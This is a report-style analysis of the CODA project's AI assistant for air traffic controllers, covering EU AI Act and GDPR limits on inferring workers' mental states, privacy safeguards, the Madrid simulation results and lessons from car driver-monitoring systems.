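Controllers' associations have been involved in CODA from the start. The international federation, IFATCA, reviewed and approved the concept document before the project submitted it. According to the document, acceptance of monitoring may depend on which tools are chosen and how private data is handled. IFATCA's approval of a research document does not mean that it accepts monitoring in control rooms, let alone alerts to supervisors.

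The project also presented its concept to an advisory board in December 2023. The eight external members represented regulators, controllers' associations, other research projects and the trade press. Many favoured a system that adapts to the controller's condition, according to SESAR 3 JU. This supports giving the estimate to the first recipient in the table, the adaptive system, but doesn't show what the associations think about the other three.

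### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to employers who use such systems as well as the companies that sell them, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains.

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, but the European Commission interprets the term broadly. EEG, heart signals, eye tracking and even how a person types count as biometric data. A workload figure calculated from the number of aircraft and pending tasks would not count, so systems that adapt to traffic or task load alone should be outside the ban.

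For systems that do use bodily signals, the answer depends on the state they estimate:

| State | Does the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No | The law treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Stress | Probably, unless it poses a specific danger | The Commission rejects general stress monitoring at work |
| Vigilance | Probably, with the same exception | The Commission treats inferring boredom or students' attention as covered |
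| Workload | Unclear, probably not | It is not an emotion in the usual sense, but the Commission reads "emotion" widely |

Fatigue is the clearest case, because the Act excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Nothing suggests that controllers would be treated differently, and drowsiness detection should be excluded too.

Monitoring stress is harder to justify, because the Commission doesn't accept health or safety as a reason for general monitoring of stress levels at work. An employer may not measure workers' anxiety from their stress levels, or measure their boredom, unless high stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger. The Commission's examples are work with dangerous machines and chemicals. Controlling aircraft probably qualifies too, though the Commission doesn't mention it and courts have the final word.

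Whether the ban on emotion recognition covers vigilance monitoring depends on how the system detects vigilance. The Commission allows a school to track where students look during an online exam, but not to infer their interest or attention with an emotion recognition system. By analogy, software that points out an aircraft the controller hasn't looked at is probably outside the ban. An EEG score for inattention is more likely to be covered, and may need the safety exception.

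The Commission gives no example involving mental workload. A designer can argue that workload is the amount of capacity a task takes up, not an emotion like happiness or anger. But if the software's score mostly reflects stress, calling it "workload" is unlikely to change its legal status.

### How far the safety exception goes

The exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. The Commission requires an explicit need, limits on time and scale, and safeguards such as a written expert opinion in advance. It also asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Employers may not use the data for anything else, including performance reviews, and they must consult workers or their representatives before introducing the technology.

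CODA would have to meet these conditions for stress, and perhaps for vigilance. This is difficult partly because the project also aims to increase airspace capacity and efficiency, which are not safety reasons. It is also difficult because Hilburn and others' experiment with traffic-triggered help suggests that a less intrusive method can work in a busy sector. The legal case for using bodily signals is stronger in a quiet sector, where traffic reveals less about the controller's state.

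CODA's single mental-state index makes compliance harder because it combines fatigue, which is outside the ban, with stress, which the ban probably covers. Removing stress from the index would lose little because the stress forecasts were so weak. A separate fatigue alert could then run without relying on the safety exception.

The Thales tool would also face closer scrutiny now than it did in 2021, because it rated emotional workload and alerted supervisors to stress. A city could argue that its camera operators protect lives, but that argument is weaker for a cybersecurity centre whose main concern is theft or fraud.

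### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the ban on inferring emotions at work. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the changes to the list of banned practices deal with AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act include emotion recognition and employment. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the obligations on those uses.

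These dates matter because a stress detector that qualifies for the safety exception still counts as high-risk. Fatigue detection doesn't fall into the high-risk biometrics category, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that an AI system may qualify as high-risk if its output heavily influences how employers evaluate workers, even when a manager makes the final decision. The same fatigue detector could therefore face lighter rules when it only prompts a break than when its readings feed into an annual review.

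The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", another category that can make a system high-risk. A system counts only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency is excluded. The developer of an assistant like CODA therefore has a reason to describe it as a convenience, but doing so will make it hard to claim the safety exception for stress monitoring.

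### Health data and drowsy drivers

A system outside the AI Act's ban may still be unlawful under other rules, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law. A single reading of "tired" may not reveal much about someone's health, but months of readings that point to a sleep disorder almost certainly do.

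The GDPR's special protection for biometric data doesn't automatically cover EEG. The European Commission notes that the GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, while the AI Act's definition doesn't require this. The health-data rules are therefore likely to matter more for a system like CODA.

Consent is a weak basis for monitoring at work. The Commission expects that employers who use emotion recognition will also need consent under data protection law. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an operator who fears losing shifts can't easily refuse. An employer would be wise to find another legal basis and treat the operator's agreement as an additional protection.

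The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation lets systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers keep only the data they need to work. The systems must delete this data immediately after processing and may never make it available to third parties, so in effect only the car and the driver may have the estimate.

Applying the whole rule to air traffic control would be a mistake. A tired driver can pull over, but a controller can't leave a sector until someone else takes it, so at least one other person has to know that relief is needed. The requirement to delete data is easier to adopt, because a supervisor who has to find a replacement now has no use for last month's readings.

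### Limiting how far the estimate spreads

The simplest protection is to process the signals at the controller's workstation. CODA's decision logic needs only a label and a confidence figure, so the raw EEG never has to leave the computer that analyses it. Since the forecasts use a five-minute window, the software could continuously delete older signals. The personal models also need protection, because they are built from hours of someone's brain and heart data and an employer could keep them long after deleting the daily readings.

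Logs are more difficult because investigators need to know why the automation acted. The log could record that the conditions for Proactive-Strong were met without recording the estimate, but anyone who knows the traffic at the time could often work out the estimate. A stricter option is to seal the logs and open them only for safety investigations. Controllers may also want logs to be available for investigations, since a log could show that the assistant made a mistake.

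A message to the supervisor can leave out the diagnosis and name only the action, such as "relief needed, sector 3, within 20 minutes" or "consider splitting sector 3". The supervisor can respond to either without seeing a stress score. The supervisor might still guess at fatigue from the first message and overload from the second, but would learn no more than from a colleague who asked for help.

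The controller could also receive the alert first and decide whether to pass it on. If they don't respond within a few minutes, the system could notify the supervisor itself. This gives controllers some control over who sees the estimate, while ensuring the supervisor is still alerted if someone is too drowsy to respond. Tired controllers who feel fine may dismiss the alert, so the system might also need to notify the supervisor after repeated dismissals. Controllers should know that rule before they start work.

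Team averages offer less privacy than they seem to. The Thales tool can show readings for a whole team instead of individuals, but in a team of two, anyone who knows the average m and their own score x can calculate the other person's score as 2m − x. Averages over large groups and long periods protect privacy better and are also the most useful to an employer. If fatigue is high in the last two hours of every night shift, the employer can change the roster without knowing who was tired.

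Some people may want a detailed record for themselves. The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training at work if the results aren't shared with human resources staff and can't affect assessments or promotion. A controller could therefore review their own readings after a shift, as long as nobody else can see them.

Consent is meaningful only if the system also works for people who refuse. CODA could treat a refusal like a sensor failure and cap assistance at Proactive-Light, so a controller without sensors would still get offers of help. The log shouldn't distinguish refusals from failures. Colleagues will still notice who isn't wearing a headband, so the employer also has to promise, preferably in a collective agreement, that refusing won't affect anyone's shifts, pay or prospects. The AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection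 than it does.

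## What do tests of complete systems show?

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of a system, such as a trigger, a lamp or an alarm. CODA's final simulation, held in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025, combined live sensing, forecasts, a display and a transfer of work while controllers handled realistic traffic. The evidence from cars is very different, because millions of drivers already receive warnings about their own state.

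### The Madrid simulation

The four controllers who took part worked a high-altitude sector of Madrid's airspace, from 34,500 to 66,000 feet. They spoke by radio to "pseudo-pilots" who steered the simulated aircraft. CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan* (2024) allotted about 50 minutes to each run, followed by a ten-minute questionnaire and a group discussion.

Bonelli describes three traffic patterns. In the first, traffic grew steadily, to test whether CODA could help as workload built up. In the second, traffic fell gradually, to show how the controller and the system adapted after a busy period. The third had two sharp peaks separated by moderate traffic.

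The prototype was much simpler than the design Veyrié and colleagues later published. It moved whole flights instead of single tasks. It had two levels of autonomy, and the controller had to approve each transfer only at the lower one.

The software proposed a flight two to five minutes before the flight entered the sector. A yellow circle marked the flights the assistant was handling. On CODA's separate screen, controllers could see current and predicted traffic, task load and mental state, find out why CODA had intervened, and transfer flights to or from the assistant.

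Because CODA had no live connection to the simulator, an observer recorded the controller's actions on a tablet, and the task predictor worked from those records. According to CODA's description of the platform, the team also planned to run the predictor beforehand to select the flights CODA would propose. The assistant therefore had less to compute during a run than it would in a control room.

The "AI" assistant was played by a controller at a second position, who handled the flights given to it, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The planned timetable had 11 runs and alternated the two roles between positions, which suggests that the participants took turns playing the assistant. This was a reasonable way to test the handover of work, but the controllers were handing flights to a trained colleague, whose work is easier to trust than that of new software.

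### What improved and what did not

The team measured mental states with an eight-electrode EEG headset and sensors for pulse and skin conductance. It also used questionnaires, observation and the simulator's records of each flight. Bonelli presented the results in December 2025, in words and without effect sizes:

| Outcome | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
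| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Safety in normal traffic | Maintained |
| Conflicts in peak traffic | Fewer |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Flights through the sector | No measurable change |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable change |

Controllers also found the allocation of flights logical and efficient, and their own responsibilities relatively clear.

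The drop in conflicts, apparently the most important result, is hard to interpret because of the Wizard of Oz method. When CODA was on, a second trained controller handled some of the traffic. Two controllers would probably have fewer conflicts than one even if the software had chosen the flights badly. The result supports sharing work at busy times but gives little indication of what an automated assistant would achieve.

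The comparison with ordinary working has another weakness. The CODA team planned to use runs from a November 2024 simulation as the baseline, instead of running sessions without the assistant in the same week. The team also used sensor data from that simulation to calibrate the equipment for each controller, so at least some of the same people apparently took part in both simulations. By March they would have known the simulator and the sector better, which could have reduced their stress even if the assistant had no effect.

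The unchanged number of flights is weak evidence against a gain in capacity, because the team had prepared the traffic in advance and a controller with capacity to spare had few extra aircraft to accept. Bonelli expects that CODA will "likely enable" an increase in capacity, but this remains a prediction.

With four participants, hardly any result could be statistically convincing. If CODA had no effect and each person's stress was equally likely to be higher or lower with it than without it, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125), well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Several runs per person give more data, but they don't make four people more representative of controllers in general. According to the research plan, the sample was too small for statistical significance but adequate for a concept at this early stage.

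### Did workload improve?

The project has published two different results for workload. A summary that CODA (2025) posted on its website in July and edited on 25 November reports "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". Bonelli's presentation, given about a week after that edit, reports no significant change in workload.

Both statements could be loosely true. The website summary combines the results of a concept workshop, the earlier simulation and the final one. It omits how workload was measured and whether the improvement was significant. A small drop in average workload could have been reported as an improvement in the summary and as no significant change in the presentation. The questionnaires and the EEG could also have given different results.

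Bonelli's version is the better guide to the final simulation because it refers to that trial specifically and explains a result that was unwelcome for a project meant to prevent overload. The trial did not demonstrate a reduction in workload, but it was too small to rule one out.

### The work of watching the assistant

Bonelli says the lack of change occurred because controllers were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. The effort of learning should fade with practice, but monitoring may continue for as long as the controller remains responsible for the sector.

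Monitoring can easily cancel out the benefit of delegation. Suppose a routine flight crosses the sector in 15 minutes and normally takes 60 seconds of the controller's attention. If the controller delegates it, they spend 10 seconds reading and approving the proposal, then 5 seconds on each check:

| How often the controller checks | Number of checks | Total attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
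| Every 5 minutes | 3 | 25 s | Saves 35 s |
| Every 3 minutes | 5 | 35 s | Saves 25 s |
| Every minute | 15 | 85 s | Costs an extra 25 s |

These invented numbers illustrate how the same assistant can reduce one controller's workload and increase another's. At high autonomy, the controller would save the time spent approving each proposal, but might check more often because the system had chosen the flight.

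Controllers had anticipated this in the workshops that Veyrié and colleagues describe. They said they would not adopt a system that needed constant verification, and one remarked, "You don't want to lose time by checking". They suggested demonstrating the benefit in demanding sequences of five to ten minutes, which the two traffic peaks in Madrid resembled.

Delegating whole flights probably made the monitoring harder. The controller can check a transponder code once, but a flight keeps moving and can come into conflict with the controller's own aircraft at any point in the sector. Dividing traffic by flight does let two people work in parallel without passing each task back and forth. It works best for aircraft that cross the sector without coming near other aircraft, which is Bonelli's example of a flight to delegate. These flights also need the least attention, so delegating them saves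 the controller the least work.

Practice might reduce the checking, but a controller who stops looking at the assistant's flights will be slower to notice a mistake, despite having more spare attention. In Madrid, a drop in workload alone could have meant either that CODA was helping or that controllers had stopped supervising it. A longer trial should therefore measure both workload and how long controllers take to detect a planned error by the assistant.

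### The Human-Machine Performance Envelope

CODA assessed the cooperation between controller and assistant with an index called the Human-Machine Performance Envelope (HMPE). The name comes from the human performance envelope, which Bittner introduced in 1985 and which is the range of conditions within which a person's performance stays acceptable. Several factors together define this range, so a person can sometimes compensate for a bad value on one, such as high workload, if the others are favourable.

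*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) reports an attempt to measure the original, human-only envelope. Twenty professional controllers at ENAC worked through 24 minutes of dense traffic, and 17 provided usable data. They had advanced automation for the first eight minutes, ordinary tools for the next eight, and the automation again, now with faults, for the last eight.

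The researchers used EEG to estimate workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort. They calculated how well each factor's recent history predicted each of the others, after accounting for the rest. The strength of these links determined the area of a five-sided shape. The area was larger when controllers performed at their best, and it correlated with performance.

The measure of performance is open to question, however. Every minute, controllers rated how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic, and an expert rated each phase. The researchers combined these ratings with the time a controller took to answer:

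performance = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) × (1 ÷ response time)

They divided the expert's rating by the self-rating to correct for people who overrate or underrate themselves. But a controller with an expert rating and a self-rating of 5 out of 5 gets a ratio of 1, and so does a controller with two ratings of 2. If they answer equally fast, they receive the same score. A controller who answers at the same speed, with an expert rating of 3 and a self-rating of 2, gets a ratio of 1.5 and outscores them both. A correlation with this index is therefore weak evidence that the envelope tracks how well someone controls traffic.

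CODA's version adds the machine. As Bonelli presents it, the HMPE combines three kinds of data:

- **Mental states**, which come from the sensors and include workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress.
- **Interaction with the AI**, which questionnaires measure through trust, acceptance, situation awareness and how well controllers understood the system.
- **Results**, which system logs provide, such as flight paths, safety and the number of instructions.

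Measures of the controller's state are more useful when combined with system logs and traffic results. A controller could be relaxed because the assistant was working well or because they had not noticed its mistakes, and the logs would help to tell which. Traffic results could also be good even when the controller was exhausted.

Bonelli calls the framework a "strong indicator" of collaboration between controller and AI. To establish that, the team would need to compare the framework's index with a separate measure of good collaboration. The index already includes trust, safety and mental state, so a session in which they improve will automatically score well. A single score can also hide the result that matters most to a designer. If stress falls, the score may rise even though the assistant has not reduced the controller's workload.

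In the research plan, the index also serves both to monitor the joint performance of controller and AI and to propose strategies to improve it. SESAR Joint Undertaking similarly describes the envelope as a way to maximise the effectiveness of their interaction. A system that adapts to raise a score may do so without improving the work, so its success should be judged by a separate measure. For CODA, independent observers could judge recordings of the traffic without knowing whether the assistant was on.

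### What Madrid leaves open about state estimates

All the controllers could look up their mental state on the CODA screen. The trial did not compare this with a permanent display, a one-word alert or no state information. We therefore can't tell from the favourable comments about the system whether the controllers in CODA's workshops were right to want so little of this information. Any fall in stress could have come from the shared traffic, the information on the screen or greater familiarity with the simulator.

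The trial also provides little evidence on whether the system needed a mental-state estimate. CODA's forecasts of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance were based on the list of flights and the simulation time, and the team had set the model's parameters using data from the November simulation. During a run, the forecasts therefore largely converted expected traffic into expected strain. The sensors provided a separate reading of the controller's current state every minute, but no comparison condition triggered the same help based on traffic alone.

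A direct comparison would need many more people. Researchers would need about 34 controllers, each trying both displays, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between them. Medium-sized here means that the average change is half its standard deviation across controllers. Detecting an improvement as large as the standard deviation would take about ten controllers. That number is realistic for a simulator trial, so a first experiment could at least test whether the choice of display has a large effect.

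### Warnings in ordinary cars

Driver monitoring in cars is used on a much larger scale than CODA. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation made drowsiness warnings compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. It made distraction warnings compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

The drowsiness system has to work at speeds above 70 km/h. It must warn drivers whose drowsiness matches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. The rules don't require a camera, and a car may infer drowsiness from steering. The distraction system tracks the driver's gaze. It must respond when the driver has looked down, for instance at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

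These rules require a warning and leave the driving to the driver. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, goes further by giving credit for monitoring that can change how the car responds, for example by making collision warnings more sensitive when the driver is distracted. This is adaptive automation on a small scale, because the driver keeps every task and the state estimate only changes how early another system gives its warning.

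Drivers respond to attention reminders, but they also learn what the reminders require. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. The car could steer and control its speed, but the driver had to stay attentive, which the car checked mainly by sensing small movements of the steering wheel. Over more than 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,900 warnings, or about one every three miles.

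Drivers usually responded to the reminders within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, and escalated warnings became rarer as they gained experience. By the measure of compliance, the reminders worked very well. But about half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel and had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor, which is easier than paying attention, and they became more likely to look away or do something else around the time of a warning.

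The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether the drivers would have been even less attentive without them. It does show that a drop in serious warnings is poor evidence of better attention. The earlier studies of drowsy drivers are more encouraging, since feedback made people slightly less drowsy in real traffic. It is also harder for drivers to fake being alert than to keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention.

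Annoyed drivers may turn a system off and lose its benefit. An earlier IIHS survey of nearly 1,000 cars at dealerships found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems in only about half. The lane systems respond to the car's position rather than the driver's state, but like attention reminders, they often interrupt people who believe they are driving well. EU rules let carmakers offer a way to turn off drowsiness and distraction warnings, provided the warnings come back on at the next start. This keeps a driver from disabling them for years in a moment of irritation, though the driver can still turn them off on every trip.

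### From drivers to controllers

The clearest lesson for air traffic control is that a simple response does not prove attention. If CODA required controllers to press a button to confirm that they were alert, they would learn to press it whether or not they were. A gaze tracker that prompts them to look at a neglected aircraft has a milder form of this weakness, because even a glance counts as a response. A planned test, such as a small discrepancy that the controller should notice, would be a better check, but it adds work and is safer in a simulator than in live traffic.

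The number of warnings also matters for both drivers and controllers. At 60 miles per hour, one warning every three miles is one every three minutes. A controller who received state alerts at that rate would get 40 in a two-hour session. Drivers could dismiss each warning with a slight movement of the hand, but a controller would have to read each alert and decide whether it called for a break.

The definition of inattention is harder to transfer from driving to air traffic control. A driver who looks down for several seconds is usually neglecting the road, but a controller who looks away from the radar may be reading flight data, arranging a handover or talking to the planner. CODA's assistant screen would draw the controller's eyes away from the traffic, so a time limit copied from cars could penalise controllers for using it.

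The final step of a car's response doesn't transfer to air traffic control either. Some cars slow down and stop if the driver doesn't react, which makes it acceptable to keep escalating the warnings. An assistant can't stop a sector full of aircraft, so its warnings would have to end with a call for another controller to take over.
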